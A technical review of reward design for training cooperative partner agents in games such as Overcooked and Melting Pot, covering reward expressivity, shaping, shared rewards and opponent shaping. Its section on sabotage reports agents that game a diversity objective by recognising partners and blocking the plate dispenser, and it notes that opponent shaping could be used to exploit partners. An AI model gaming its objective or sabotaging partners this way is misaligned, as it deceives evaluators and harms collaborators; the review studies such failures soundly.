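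### A reward for any fixed policy

Yu and colleagues proved for Hidden-Utility Self-Play (Lemma 5.1) that, for any policy π that gives each action a probability in each state of the game, some hidden reward Rₕ has an equilibrium in which the partner follows π and the teammate receives the game's own reward Rₜ. Rewards therefore seem sufficient to specify partner behaviour.

The proof has three steps:

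1. Give the teammate a policy that is a best response to π under Rₜ. The teammate's half of the equilibrium then holds automatically.
2. Treat this teammate as part of the partner's surroundings. The partner now has a one-player problem, in which the chances of reaching each next state already include what the teammate will do.
3. Work backwards from π to a reward that makes π the best policy in the one-player problem.

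The third step relies on a form of reinforcement learning that adds a bonus for unpredictable behaviour, called an entropy bonus, with a weight α. Let Q(s, a) be the total the partner can expect, bonuses included, if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. With the bonus, the best policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/α). If a* is the action that π chooses most often in state s, the totals therefore have to satisfy:

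Q(s, a) − Q(s, a*) = α log [π(a | s) / π(a* | s)]

Yu and colleagues let the reward for a* be any number b(s), and the equation then determines the rewards for the other actions. Suppose a cook holding an onion puts it down with probability 0.9 and waits with probability 0.1. With α = 1, waiting has to be worth log(0.1/0.9), or about −2.2, compared with putting the onion down. If both actions led to the same future, rewards of 0 and −2.2 would work, and so would 100 and 97.8. (An action that π never takes would need an infinitely negative reward, so strictly the construction requires every action to have some chance.)

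The lemma is of limited use to a designer because its construction requires the probability of every action in every state. A designer who knew those probabilities would already have the policy and could run it as a program. The resulting reward may also need a separate number for each state-action pair, whereas Yu and colleagues drew only six numbers for each partner in their onion kitchens.

Training with the reward also may not produce π. Without the entropy bonus, the lemma would be trivially true, because a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy a best response. The bonus makes π the only best response to the teammate from step 1, but the game may have other equilibria with other teammates, and training could settle on one of those.

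Finally, π depends only on the current state. Yu and colleagues describe the people it can represent as "non-adaptive". The lemma does not cover a cook who stops helping because the other cook blocked the way a minute ago, unless the state records who blocked whom.

### A bot that cleans only if others clean

Leibo and colleagues wanted a responsive bot for Clean Up, the Melting Pot game in which apples grow only if somebody cleans the river. The bot should clean if another player is cleaning and otherwise look for apples. Players earn 1 point for each apple they eat. The river is some way from the orchard, so a player has to stop eating to clean it.

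Suppose the designer tries an event-based reward. Let x be 1 if the bot cleans at this step and 0 if it doesn't, and let y be 1 if another player cleans. With a points for the bot's own cleaning and b points for the other player's, the reward is:

R = ax + by

The bot's gain from cleaning is the reward with x = 1 minus the reward with x = 0:

(a + by) − by = a

The other player's cleaning cancels out, so the bot gets *a* points for cleaning whether or not the other player also cleans, for any value of *b*.

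This calculation covers the reward at a single step, but the total reward over a game can still depend on what others do. One cleaner may be too slow to get the apples growing, so cleaning may be worthwhile only when a second bot helps. A bot rewarded for apples might therefore learn to clean only when others are already cleaning. But that would depend on how quickly the river gets dirty and how fast apples grow, and the designer would have no direct way to set when the bot joins in.

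A combined event solves this part of the problem. The product xy is 1 only if both players clean, so the designer can use R = −x + 2xy:

| | No other player cleans | Another player cleans |
|---|---|---|
| Bot cleans | −1 | +1 |
| Bot doesn't clean | 0 | 0 |

The reward is still a sum of points for events, but the events now include "cleaning while another player cleans". Yu and colleagues' definition allows such events because an event can depend on both players' actions.

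But the new reward has side effects. Suppose the other player will start cleaning after seeing the bot clean for five steps. The bot loses 5 points while cleaning alone, then earns 100 over the next 100 steps of cleaning together. Its best policy is therefore to clean first, which the designer didn't want. If the other player has the same reward, both players cleaning can be an equilibrium, but so can neither cleaning, because a player whose partner never cleans only loses points by starting. If all seven players have this reward, they could all stay at the river and leave the apples uneaten.

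In Melting Pot's King of the Hill game, Leibo and colleagues trained some bots with a reward of 1 point for zapping an opponent out of the game while their own team controlled the hill. One group learned to wait where opponents re-enter the game and zap them there, although the reward did not depend on location or waiting. These bots still played well under the game's normal reward.

Rewards can also compare players by degree. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, trained groups of five agents in Clean Up with an extra reward based on how much each had cleaned recently. If c is the agent's own amount and m is the group's average, the extra reward is:

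−α max(m − c, 0) − β max(c − m, 0)

The weight α is between 2.4 and 3.0 and β is between 0.16 and 0.20, so an agent loses much more reward for falling behind the group than for getting ahead of it. With α = 2.7, β = 0.18 and the average treated as fixed, an agent one unit behind the others gains 2.7 by cleaning one more unit. If nobody has cleaned anything, cleaning one unit reduces its reward by 0.18.

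The agents cleaned more and earned more when they could see how much each player had contributed than when the researchers scrambled this information. In a study with 120 people, groups also cleaned more and earned more when players were identifiable than when they were anonymous. The successful groups of both agents and people took turns cleaning the river instead of assigning each member a stretch of it. Hughes and colleagues suggest that turn-taking is easier to discover because apples reliably run short soon after a cleaner returns to the orchard.

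This is good evidence that a reward can make cleaning depend on what others do. But the reward contains nothing about taking turns, so the designers got a form of cooperation they had not specified. Agents also need to observe the contributions the reward compares, or they cannot learn to respond to them.

### What step-by-step rewards cannot express

A combined event can refer to what other players are doing now. Behaviour that depends on the past is harder to capture, because the usual reward, a Markov reward, depends only on the current state, the action and sometimes the next state.

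Suppose a cook meets a teammate at two doorways, one after the other. The designer doesn't mind which side the cook takes, provided it is the same side both times. Let r₁ and r₂ be the rewards at the two doorways. If L and R stand for left and right, the four possible policies have these totals:

LL: r₁(L) + γr₂(L)

RR: r₁(R) + γr₂(R)

LR: r₁(L) + γr₂(R)

RL: r₁(R) + γr₂(L)

Whatever points the designer chooses, the totals for the two consistent policies (LL and RR) add up to the same number as the totals for the two inconsistent ones (LR and RL). The consistent policies therefore can't both score higher than the inconsistent ones.

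Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that some tasks cannot be expressed by any Markov reward, whether a task is defined as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of possible sequences of states and actions. In one of their examples, an agent on a grid should always move in the same direction, and any direction is acceptable. They also sampled random sets of acceptable policies in very small environments and found that almost every type of environment had some sets that no reward could express. The proportion of such sets rose as the acceptable policies became less alike.

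The designer can easily avoid this limitation in the doorway example. If the state includes the side the cook took at the first doorway, the designer can give a point for taking that side again. The designer could also train one cook to keep left and another to keep right, which would be enough for a pool of training partners.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) states exactly which sets of policies a Markov reward can make optimal. Such a reward in effect marks one or more actions as best in each state, and a policy is optimal if it uses only marked actions. No Markov reward can therefore make "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only optimal policy, because if that mixture is optimal, so is always playing rock. A script can play the mixture by drawing a random number. Yu and colleagues' proof can handle random policies because the entropy bonus, which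 is separate from the reward, favours an even mixture when the actions are otherwise equally good.

Abel and colleagues give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward if one exists and reports if none does. Given a set of acceptable policies, it compares each one with the policies that differ from it by a single action, and looks for a reward under which the acceptable policies earn more. Its running time is polynomial in the size of the problem, but it needs a complete description of the environment and the acceptable policies.

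Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a working reward in each of two environments without any single reward that works in both. For an agent working with a teammate, a change of teammate is a change of environment, as in the second step of Yu and colleagues' proof. A reward that produces the right behaviour with one teammate could therefore produce the wrong behaviour with another.

### Trained skills and written rules

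When a single reward does not capture the partner behaviour they want, Leibo and colleagues train several skills with separate rewards and use a short script to choose among them. They call this method Puppet.

For the river-cleaning bot, the skills are cleaning and eating, and in simplified form the program has two rules:

1. If at least one other player is cleaning, set the goal to "clean".
2. Otherwise, set the goal to "eat".

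One neural network learns both skills. Besides the usual image of its surroundings, it receives the current goal as a list of zeros with a single 1, such as (1, 0) for "clean" and (0, 1) for "eat". The network turns this list into a set of numbers, e, that it adjusts during training. It also produces several component policies, πz, and mixes them:

π(a | x) = Σ over z of wz πz(a | x), with w = SoftMax(e)

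Here x is what the bot observes, and the SoftMax function turns e into positive weights that add up to 1. Suppose there are two components, which step towards the river with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. If the goal "clean" gives them weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the bot steps towards the river with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. If "eat" gives them weights of 0.1 and 0.9, the probability is 0.18. The network learns the weights, instead of the designer assigning a component to each goal, so goals can share a component that is useful for both.

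During training, the goal switches at random intervals and the bot earns rewards for following its current goal, so it practises changing tasks in the middle of a game. The written rules choose the goals only once the bot is ready for use.

Random switching also avoids the main side effect of the combined event, which is that a bot trained with R = −x + 2xy can get more reward by persuading another player to clean. A Puppet bot can't influence which goal comes next during training, so training doesn't reward it for learning to persuade others.

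The condition is also easy to change. Leibo and colleagues made a more suspicious version of the bot that cleans only if at least two other players do. Two cleaners are usually the most efficient number in Clean Up, but when two of the agents under test clean, the suspicious bot joins them as a third. If one agent goes back to the orchard because three seems too many, the bot leaves too, and the remaining cleaner can't keep up with the pollution, so the agents do best to accept three cleaners.

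The same approach can give a bot a memory for past events. In Melting Pot's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players who cooperate earn 3 points each, and two who defect earn 1 each. If only one defects, the defector earns 4 and the other player nothing. One version of the "grim reciprocator", Leibo and colleagues' bot that stops cooperating after repeated defections, has roughly these rules:

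1. Start with the goal of collecting "cooperate" objects and a count of zero.
2. Add one to the count whenever a partner defects.
3. When the count reaches two, change the goal to collecting "defect" objects for the rest of the game.

Another version changes its goal after a single defection. Neither version keeps track of who defected, so the bots also retaliate against innocent players, including one another, and soon they all defect. An agent visiting a group of these bots can gain a point by defecting against a cooperator, but from then on it risks earning 1 point per encounter instead of 3. Since every game lasts 1,000 steps, its best plan is probably to cooperate until nearly the end and then defect.

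A single reward might not produce the same bot, even if the designer adds the count to the state and changes the points when the count reaches two. If "defect" objects happened to be easier to collect, the bot would do best by getting others to defect against it as soon as possible.

The Puppet method shares some drawbacks with scripts. Somebody has to choose the thresholds, and real partners are unlikely to change their behaviour so abruptly. The method also requires a training run and a set of event detectors, so it makes most sense when the skills are hard to program and the conditions are simple.

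Some behaviour that looks conditional does not need a written rule. In one Melting Pot game, pairs of players must defend an apple-filled room with two entrances, and each player must trust the other to guard one of them. Existing agents had great difficulty learning such trust, so Leibo and colleagues instead penalised their bots for crossing an invisible line down the middle of the room. Each bot then guarded its own half and picked apples only there, which made it a good partner for an agent capable of trust.

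The designer can also change which partners a bot trains with. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, Leibo and colleagues trained some bots on the game's ordinary reward alongside others that almost always cooperated or almost always defected. The first group learned to watch what other players collected and to seek out the cooperators.

### Learning to reciprocate

A more general method also relies on varied partners but needs no written conditions. Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, trained agents that shared random amounts of reward with each other and were unsure how much they shared.

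Baker's main test was a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Two cooperators earn 2 points each, and two defectors earn nothing. If only one player defects, the defector earns 4 and the other loses 2. Suppose an agent's training reward gives a weight of s to the other player's points and 1 − s to its own. If the other player cooperates, the agent gets 2 for cooperating and the following for defecting:

4(1 − s) − 2s = 4 − 6s

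If the other player cooperates, cooperating is better when s is more than 1/3. If the other player defects, cooperating gives 6s − 2 and defecting gives 0, so the threshold is again 1/3. In a single round, an agent that cares enough about the other player should therefore cooperate whatever the other player does, and one that doesn't should defect.

The weights change from game to game, so agents meet both kinds of partner in training. Each agent sees only a noisy version of the weights, and the amount of noise differs between agents. An agent that can't tell whether its partner is a friend has a reason to watch what the partner does and respond to it. For the final test, Baker removed the sharing and the noise, so each agent played only for its own points.

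Agents trained in the ordinary way learned to always defect. Those trained with Baker's method mostly cooperated with each other. They also defected more against a partner that always defected than against one that always cooperated, so they had learned some reciprocity, although the reward had no term for it and nobody had hand-coded a rule for it.

The results depended on how the uncertainty was set up. When both agents saw the same noisy weights with the same noise level, they never learned to reciprocate and went back to defecting. When the noise level was the same but each agent saw different noisy weights, they learned to cooperate but often kept cooperating with a partner that always defected. It also helped to have agents play with earlier versions of their policies 10 per cent of the time.

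In a three-player game, two agents play each round while the third watches. Baker kept one agent out until the last round, then paired it with a player it had only observed. The agent usually defected against a player that had always defected and cooperated with one that had always cooperated. In a harder test, Baker checked whether an agent would remember a cooperative partner after that partner had played with a defector. The agents favoured the cooperative partner, by up to 60 per cent in some runs, but were far from consistent.

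Results in more complex games were promising but less complete. In a survival game with only enough food for two of the three agents, pairs formed alliances and kept the third away from the food, and one agent suffered up to 90 per cent of the deaths in a game. Pairs that trained as a fixed team still did better. Training also required many games, about 3.8 million for every 1,000 rounds of updates.

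Baker also tried the method in Clean Up. The agents reached total rewards similar to those from earlier methods, whereas ordinary selfish agents did badly. Random sharing was enough, and uncertainty made no important difference. But a high total shows only that enough cleaning took place, not whether any agent made its own cleaning depend on what the others did.

The method is therefore better suited to training agents for deployment than to building test partners. Baker argues that an agent trained only with cooperative partners may behave unpredictably when somebody defects, and random sharing gives it experience of both cooperation and defection. But a designer cannot use this method to directly specify a test bot that forgives exactly one defection, whereas the grim reciprocator's program lets the designer set this with a single number.

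## Why training can miss the behaviour the reward was meant to produce

A reward that scores one step at a time cannot produce some behaviours. Training can also fail even when the reward describes exactly what the designer wants. A learning algorithm repeats whatever has scored well so far, and what scores well depends on the partner, who is often learning at the same time.

### More than one equilibrium

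Suppose two agents each choose A or B and receive these points:

| | Partner chooses A | Partner chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent chooses A | 10 each | 0 each |
| Agent chooses B | 0 each | 8 each |

Both matching pairs are equilibria, since an agent that switches alone gets nothing. If the partner chooses A with probability p, the agent can expect 10p points from A and 8(1 − p) from B. A is the better choice when:

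10p > 8(1 − p), or p > 4/9

Two learners that start by choosing A and B equally often expect 5 points from A and 4 from B. Each therefore chooses A more often, which raises the other's expected score from A, until both settle on A and score 10 points each.

Suppose the designer gives a bonus of 4 points to any agent that chooses B. At even odds, B is worth 4 + 4 = 8 points and A is still worth 5, so both learners move to B. If the designer then removes the bonus, they stay there, because each gets 8 points by choosing B and would get 0 by switching to A alone.

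The better equilibrium still existed with the bonus in place, since an agent whose partner always chose A did best by choosing A too, earning 10 points instead of 4. But the bonus raised the value of p above which A is the better choice from 4/9 to 2/3, so A was no longer the better choice at the learners' starting point of p = 1/2.

Temporary bonuses are common. Yu and colleagues, for example, gradually reduced most of their extra rewards to zero during training. The finished policy then earns nothing from those bonuses, but a convention that formed early in training can remain.

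### Shaping that keeps the equilibria

One type of extra reward cannot create a new equilibrium or remove an old one. The designer gives each state s of the game a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for more promising states. When the game moves from state s to state s′, the agent receives the extra reward:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose γ is 1 and a cook's potential is 3 when it holds an onion and 0 when it doesn't. The cook gains 3 points by picking up an onion and loses 3 by putting it down, so it can't collect points by doing both repeatedly. The same cancellation happens over an endless sequence of steps:

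Σ γᵗ [rₜ + γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = Σ γᵗrₜ − Φ(s₀)

Every potential after the first is added once and subtracted once, so only the potential of the starting state remains. The agent can't influence where the game starts, so shaping changes the total reward of every policy by the same amount, whatever the other agents do, and the agent's best responses stay the same. *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) uses this argument to prove that the equilibria stay the same for any number of agents, whether one or all of them receive shaping rewards.

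*Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) adds that potential-based shaping is the only kind of extra reward guaranteed to leave the equilibria of every game unchanged. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that each agent's potential must also depend only on the state, not on what the other agents do.

The theorem leaves open which equilibrium the agents reach. Devlin and Kudenko tested this in a game where the first agent chooses between a safe route worth 9 points and a risky one. On the risky route, each agent picks one of two actions. They earn 10 points if they match and lose 10 if they don't. The equilibria are the safe route and the two ways of matching. Each experiment ran 100 times, with these results:

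| Extra reward | Outcome |
|---|---|
| None | The agents matched 72 per cent of the time |
| Potentials that favour matching | The agents matched 100 per cent of the time |
| Potentials that favour a mismatch | The agents took the safe route and never matched |
| Fixed bonuses, including 30 points for a mismatch | The agents settled on a mismatch |

With badly chosen potentials, the agents missed the best outcome but still reached one of the original equilibria. The fixed bonuses were worse because they changed the game. A mismatch now earned −10 + 30 = 20 points, twice as much as a match, so the agents learned to mismatch, which was the only outcome penalised in the original game.

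Devlin and Kudenko also prove that an agent with potential-based shaping learns exactly as it would without shaping if its initial estimates of how much each action is worth in each state s were higher by Φ(s). The potentials therefore affect the outcome by influencing what the agent tries first. An agent learning alone can recover from a bad start, but when several agents learn together, their early choices help determine which convention they form.

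A designer must know which equilibrium is best to choose a good potential, and many designers don't use potentials. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* notes that shaping in practice often consists of event bonuses, such as those built into Overcooked. A cook that earns 3 points for adding an ingredient to a pot keeps those points whatever happens next, so the theorem on potential-based shaping doesn't apply.

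### Partners who learned from different bonuses

Two laboratories can train agents for the same goal and still produce agents that work poorly together, because different bonuses can lead agents to form different habits. Powell, Yu and Tokekar (2026), in *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings*, give the example of self-driving cars from different companies. All the cars should reach their destinations, but their makers may weigh speed and safety differently.

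Powell and colleagues studied the problem in three Overcooked kitchens. All the partners learned from the game's own reward plus six bonuses, each with a weight between 0 and 10. Three bonuses rewarded placing an ingredient in a pot, picking up a dish and picking up a soup. The other three rewarded being close to the dish dispenser, a pot or a soup. The test partners had randomly chosen weights that the tested agents did not know. These partners learned with a standard algorithm that makes no provision for unfamiliar partners.

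To prepare an agent for these partners, Powell and colleagues chose ten sets of weights. For each set, they trained a varied group of partners and one agent that learned to work with the whole group. The ten resulting agents then voted on every move, and the most popular action won. There were four ways of choosing the weights:

- Even spread: divide each weight's range into ten equal parts and use one value from each part.
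- Prediction: train a small neural network on 41 earlier results, have it predict the scores of 1,000 random sets, and keep the best.
- Language model: show Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same 41 results and ask for ten sets that are both varied and likely to score well.
- Random: draw every weight at random.

The table gives average scores with the test partners, not counting the bonuses:

| Agent | Random3 | Random0 Medium | Unident S |
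|---|---|---|---|
| Ten votes, even spread | 131.4 | 58.7 | 69.7 |
| Ten votes, prediction | 123.2 | 59.3 | 78.5 |
| Ten votes, language model | 104.1 | 47.1 | 72.5 |
| Ten votes, random | 85.6 | 49.3 | 54.2 |
| Ten votes, same weights each time | 67.4 | 36.2 | 35.8 |
| Single agent, usual weights | 20.6 | 15.0 | 22.5 |
| Single agent, Hidden-Utility Self-Play | 26.8 | 14.8 | 24.9 |

The fifth row is the right comparison for judging the effect of varied bonuses, because it also has ten voters. The even spread and prediction methods scored between 62.2 and 119.2 per cent higher than that row. Voting itself also helped a lot, more than tripling the score in Random3 even though all ten voters had learned from the same weights. Hidden-Utility Self-Play had only one agent and no vote, so its low scores are weak evidence against its random rewards.

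Random weights did worst of the four methods, although the test partners' weights were also random. Ten random sets can easily include several that are nearly alike and others that produce agents that cook poorly. The even spread covered 97 per cent of each weight's range on average and the prediction method only 63 per cent, but the prediction method chose sets likely to produce skilled agents. Yu and colleagues similarly found that their agent did best when they removed near-duplicate partners and kept those that made soup competently.

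All the test partners learned from the same six bonuses as the agents. A partner rewarded for something else, such as keeping the counters clear, could still have habits unfamiliar to the agents. The study also had no human players.

### Scoring by sabotage

Rewards for being different carry another risk. A designer who wants varied partners may train each new one to do well with itself and badly with those that already exist. In simplified form, a new partner B is trained alongside an existing partner A to maximise:

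SP(B) − λ XP(A, B)

Here λ sets how strongly the reward favours a low cross-play score. The designer hopes B will find a different convention, such as passing onions across the counter instead of carrying them around it. But B can get the same reward by learning A's convention and not cooking whenever it is paired with A.

To do this, B has to recognise its partner. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) calls the solution a handshake. The winning team in the Melting Pot contest wrote a similar one by hand. In one example, an agent checks whether a plate has moved and sabotages the game if it hasn't. Two agents can therefore follow nearly the same convention and still score very low in cross-play.

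*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) reports sabotage in Overcooked's Cramped Room. Agents trained with a reward for low cross-play scores averaged 240 points in self-play and 1.25 in cross-play. Agents trained with CoMeDi, a method that tries to prevent sabotage by making self-play and cross-play harder to tell apart, averaged 220 and 2. The agents got these low cross-play scores by standing in front of the plate dispenser so that their partner couldn't serve anything, although the scores looked like evidence of very different conventions.

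The proposed remedy is to require every partner to be rational, meaning its policy must be a best response to at least one possible teammate. Suppose a partner can go left, go right or block the corridor. Going left is best with some teammates and going right is best with others, but blocking is never best, so the rule excludes it. The partner can still be hard to work with, but only by acting in ways that would be best with a different teammate.

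Checking this condition directly would be difficult, so Lauffer and colleagues build it into training. Each partner learns only to score well in the ordinary game, but its teammate during training is an agent called a manipulator, which learns to steer the partner towards a policy that does badly with the other partners. The partner never receives a reward for failure, and the designer discards the manipulator after training.

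With this method, agents averaged 240 points in both self-play and cross-play in Cramped Room. The designer had asked for conventions that clash, but this kitchen apparently has very few of them, and the earlier low scores came from sabotage. In a second experiment in the same kitchen, the method searched for a partner that would expose a weakness in an agent trained by self-play. It found a cook that moved anticlockwise, while the agent expected everyone to go clockwise. The two blocked each other and scored 4.6, whereas the agent scored 240 in self-play. This failure is useful to know about because a person might easily walk anticlockwise.

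*Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025) measured sabotage in a game that an agent could easily end at once by crossing a boundary. It counted how often this happened in cross-play. The paper's method, which simulates additional games from situations that arise in real ones, led to less sabotage than CoMeDi, with a similar self-play score.

ZSC-Eval has a simpler protection, since its partners keep the game's own reward and it limits the number and weight of their preferences. These limits help, but a small weight can still dominate if the event happens often. For example, a partner can receive 0.1 point for each step on which it stays still, which adds up to 40 points over 400 steps, as much as two soups. ZSC-Eval also allows the game's own reward to count for only a tenth of its usual value, which makes 40 points equal to 20 soups. A partner with both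 settings could do best by standing still while its teammate cooks.

The partner can also lose 20 points for delivering a soup, which cancels the 20 points it would earn from the game. It then has no reason to deliver soups, but still benefits when its teammate does. In a kitchen where only the partner can reach the serving area, the pair would never finish an order. Wang and colleagues' final check is therefore as important as the limits on the weights, because it discards partners that can't complete a delivery when paired with their best response.

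### Shared rewards

The most obvious way to train a cooperative agent is to reward it for what the whole group earns, but this makes the agent's own contribution hard to separate from its partners'. Suppose one cook delivers four soups while the other stands in a corner. Both receive 80 points, so the learning algorithm makes standing in the corner more likely. The idle cook's first attempts to help will probably get in the other's way and lower the score, so it can learn to do nothing. Researchers call this the "lazy agent" problem.

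A shared reward can also change what the agent should do. Suppose each player in Melting Pot's Prisoner's Dilemma receives the sum of both rewards. Two cooperators then get 3 + 3 = 6 points each, while a lone defector and its partner get 4 + 0 = 4 each:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 6 | 4 |
| Agent defects | 4 | 2 |

Cooperating is now better by 2 points whatever the partner does. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* calls this "a different game with a different answer", in which the only equilibrium is for both to cooperate. This works well if everybody has the shared reward. But an agent trained this way has no reason to watch for defectors, and it gets nothing when it meets one under the original rules.

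Leibo and colleagues trained three types of agent on their individual rewards, and also trained "prosocial" versions that shared their rewards with the group. Overall, the prosocial agents did worse with unfamiliar players. In Stag Hunt, two players earn the most by hunting a stag together, but hunting it alone is risky. Two of the prosocial types scored about as well in training as the ordinary versions, but much closer to random play in the tests. They had learned only to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them.

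Clean Up was the main exception, because only the prosocial agents learned policies clearly better than random there. The shared reward encouraged them to clean the river, since a cleaner was also rewarded for the apples that others ate.

The results changed somewhat when Agapiou and colleagues repeated the comparison with revised agents and more test scenarios. The ordinary agents still did better overall, but the prosocial ones now did better in Stag Hunt and Prisoner's Dilemma, as well as in Clean Up and two games about preserving a supply of apples. The effect of sharing rewards therefore depends on the learning algorithm, the test partners and the game.

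Which agent is better also depends on whose rewards count. Melting Pot's main score leaves out the test bots' rewards, but Leibo and colleagues measured them separately and found that bots usually earned more alongside prosocial agents. The exceptions included the cooking games, where the prosocial agents hadn't learned to do their part. People who have to work with an agent might prefer a prosocial one, though a company might want the one that earns the most for itself.

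Event-based rewards can reduce the lazy agent problem because the points go to the player who picked up the onion or returned the flag. But they don't stop defectors from exploiting a cooperative agent. To learn to resist exploitation, the agent has to practise with partners who sometimes defect, as it does in Baker's method of sharing random amounts of reward. Both Melting Pot studies conclude that a successful agent would need to balance its own interests against the group's according to the situation.

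### Tasks that are too hard to discover

An agent can't learn from a reward it never receives. In Overcooked, a pair has to complete nine steps, from fetching the first ingredient to delivering the soup, before it earns any points. Suppose that agents moving at random have a one in five chance of completing each step in time. The chance of completing all nine in one game is:

(1/5)⁹ ≈ 1 in 2 million

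Leibo and colleagues trained each agent for a billion steps, which is a million games of 1,000 steps each. With these invented odds, a pair could easily go through all of that training without finishing a soup. A bonus for just the first step of making soup would give the pair a reward to learn from in one game out of five.

None of their agents scored better than random in Melting Pot's cooking games, even with the partners they had trained with. Agapiou and colleagues again reported scores close to random in these games after switching off the small rewards for intermediate steps. Both players then had to discover the whole recipe together.

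Agapiou and colleagues trained some agents with the test bots in individual test scenarios to estimate the highest possible score. In one scenario in each of four kitchens, these agents did no better than random. A capable partner can't make up for a reward that arrives too rarely for the agent to learn what to do.

Failed training can also produce an agent that hinders its partners. In another set of cooking scenarios, an agent that chose every action at random scored higher than all the trained agents. The bots in these scenarios cooked competently, and the trained agents interfered with them, while the random agent mostly stayed out of their way.

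Bonuses for intermediate steps are the usual remedy, but they bring back the risks that agents will collect them in an unintended way or settle on a worse convention. Potential-based shaping avoids the first risk and can still speed up learning. In Devlin and Kudenko's game, agents with no shaping took 29,000 games to settle on a route. Even agents with badly chosen potentials took only about 10,000, but they settled on the safe route instead of the best one.

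Opponents can also make a task too hard, as Melting Pot's King of the Hill bots often did for agents that trained against them from the start. Self-play is gentler at first because all the players start unskilled and improve together. A designer can get a similar effect by adding less skilled partners to the training pool, as Yu and colleagues did with earlier versions of their soup-making agents.

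### Partners the designer doesn't train

All the remedies so far assume that the designer controls how both the agent and its partner are trained. Often the partner belongs to somebody else, and the designer can only change what the partner gains from its actions or how the agent behaves towards it.

*Coordinating the Crowd* (2019) takes the first approach. A central "incentive designer" changes the rewards of self-interested agents, which still choose their own actions. It looks for the change that leads the agents, once they have learned, to the outcome with the highest value for the group. In one version, it considers only changes that preserve the original equilibria, so it chooses among outcomes that were already stable. The method can use potential-based shaping for this, but it searches for the potentials because a fixed choice may lead to a worse equilibrium.

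In the game with A and B, suppose each agent starts out choosing A with probability 0.3. Without a bonus, both will settle on B, because A is worth 3 points on average and B is worth 5.6. A bonus for A must therefore exceed 2.6 points to change the outcome. With a bonus of 3, both agents start to choose A more often, and the designer can withdraw the bonus once the probability passes 4/9. In the earlier example, the same effect accidentally pushed the agents towards the worse equilibrium.

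This method assumes that the partners are learning and respond to their rewards, and that somebody has the authority to change those rewards. A city might meet these conditions with road tolls, but the maker of one kitchen robot couldn't use the method on another company's robot.

*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) presents DRIVE, a method that removes the central designer. An agent that has just done at least as well as it expected sends its reward to its neighbours as a "request". Each neighbour subtracts that reward from its own average reward and sends back the difference, which both agents use to adjust the rewards they learn from. If one agent earned 4 points and its neighbour has been averaging 1, the response is 1 − 4 = −3. The agents can compare their rewards even if the size of the rewards changes over time. But every agent has to follow the procedure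 and report its reward honestly, so DRIVE doesn't work with a partner that doesn't use it.

The other approach, opponent shaping, changes only the agent's own behaviour. An ordinary learning agent treats its partner's policy as fixed and adjusts its own policy to score more. With opponent shaping, the agent also accounts for how its behaviour will affect the partner's next learning step. Lauffer and colleagues' manipulators learn this way.

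The game with A and B shows how much difference this can make. Let p be the agent's probability of choosing A and q the partner's. The average score for each is:

U(p, q) = 10pq + 8(1 − p)(1 − q) = 18pq − 8p − 8q + 8

Suppose p = 0.5 and q = 0.3. If the agent treats q as fixed, the effect of raising p is the slope 18q − 8 = −2.6, so the agent moves towards B. The partner's slope is 18p − 8 = 1, so it first moves towards A. If each moves by a tenth of its slope at every step, both soon settle on B.

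An agent that looks ahead predicts that the partner will move to:

q′ = q + 0.1(18p − 8) = 0.4

It then works out the effect of raising p on U(p, q′), remembering that q′ also depends on p:

(18q′ − 8) + (18p − 8) × 1.8 = −0.8 + 1.8 = 1

The first part is the direct effect of choosing A more often, which is still slightly negative. The second part is the benefit of teaching the partner that A is worth choosing. Their sum is positive, so the agent moves towards A and the partner follows. If they continue with the same step size, both end up choosing A.

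*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) tested opponent shaping with language models that learned from repeated games. In Stag Hunt, pairs of ordinary learners averaged 1.30 points, and nine of their ten runs ended with both players hunting hares, the worse equilibrium. When one player used opponent shaping, the five runs consistently ended with both hunting the stag, and each player averaged about 3.96 points.

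The researchers also tried a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which they changed the shaping agent's rewards so that it earned the most from mutual cooperation. Two ordinary learners ended up defecting and earned 1 point each, while all the runs with a shaping agent ended in cooperation. Opponent shaping makes an agent better at influencing its partner's behaviour, but the agent's own reward determines which behaviour it encourages. An agent with a selfish reward could use the same ability to exploit its partner.

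The calculation works only if the partner keeps learning and the agent can predict fairly well how it will learn. In the worked example, the calculation required the partner's policy, its rewards and the size of its learning steps. Lauffer and colleagues have all this information because they train both the agent and its partner. A hand-coded partner doesn't learn, so it has no next learning step for the agent to look ahead to.

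A partner that doesn't learn can still react to how the agent treats others. In *The Reciprocity Gradient*, Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026) studied agents that rate each other. On each turn, one agent decides how much to donate to another. The recipient gains more from the donation than the giver loses, and then rates the giver. Future partners see the rating and may donate more or less because of it.

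Suppose a full donation costs 1 point and gives the recipient 3. If it raises the giver's rating by 0.5, and each point of rating raises the next partner's donation by 0.9, the giver can expect to get back:

3 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 1.35 points

The donation is therefore worth making even for a selfish agent. The real calculation is harder because one rating can affect many later partners, whose ratings then affect others. Ordinary learning methods have to discover these effects by trial and error. Lin and colleagues' agent instead models the other agents from their public behaviour and uses this to calculate how changing its own conduct would eventually affect its reward.

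The agent learned to vary its donations and ratings to suit the situation, and reached 99 per cent of the reward available from full cooperation. Four other learning methods produced agents that treated everyone the same whenever the task called for distinguishing between them. The first agent's reward was just the points from the game, and it didn't need access to the other players' programs.

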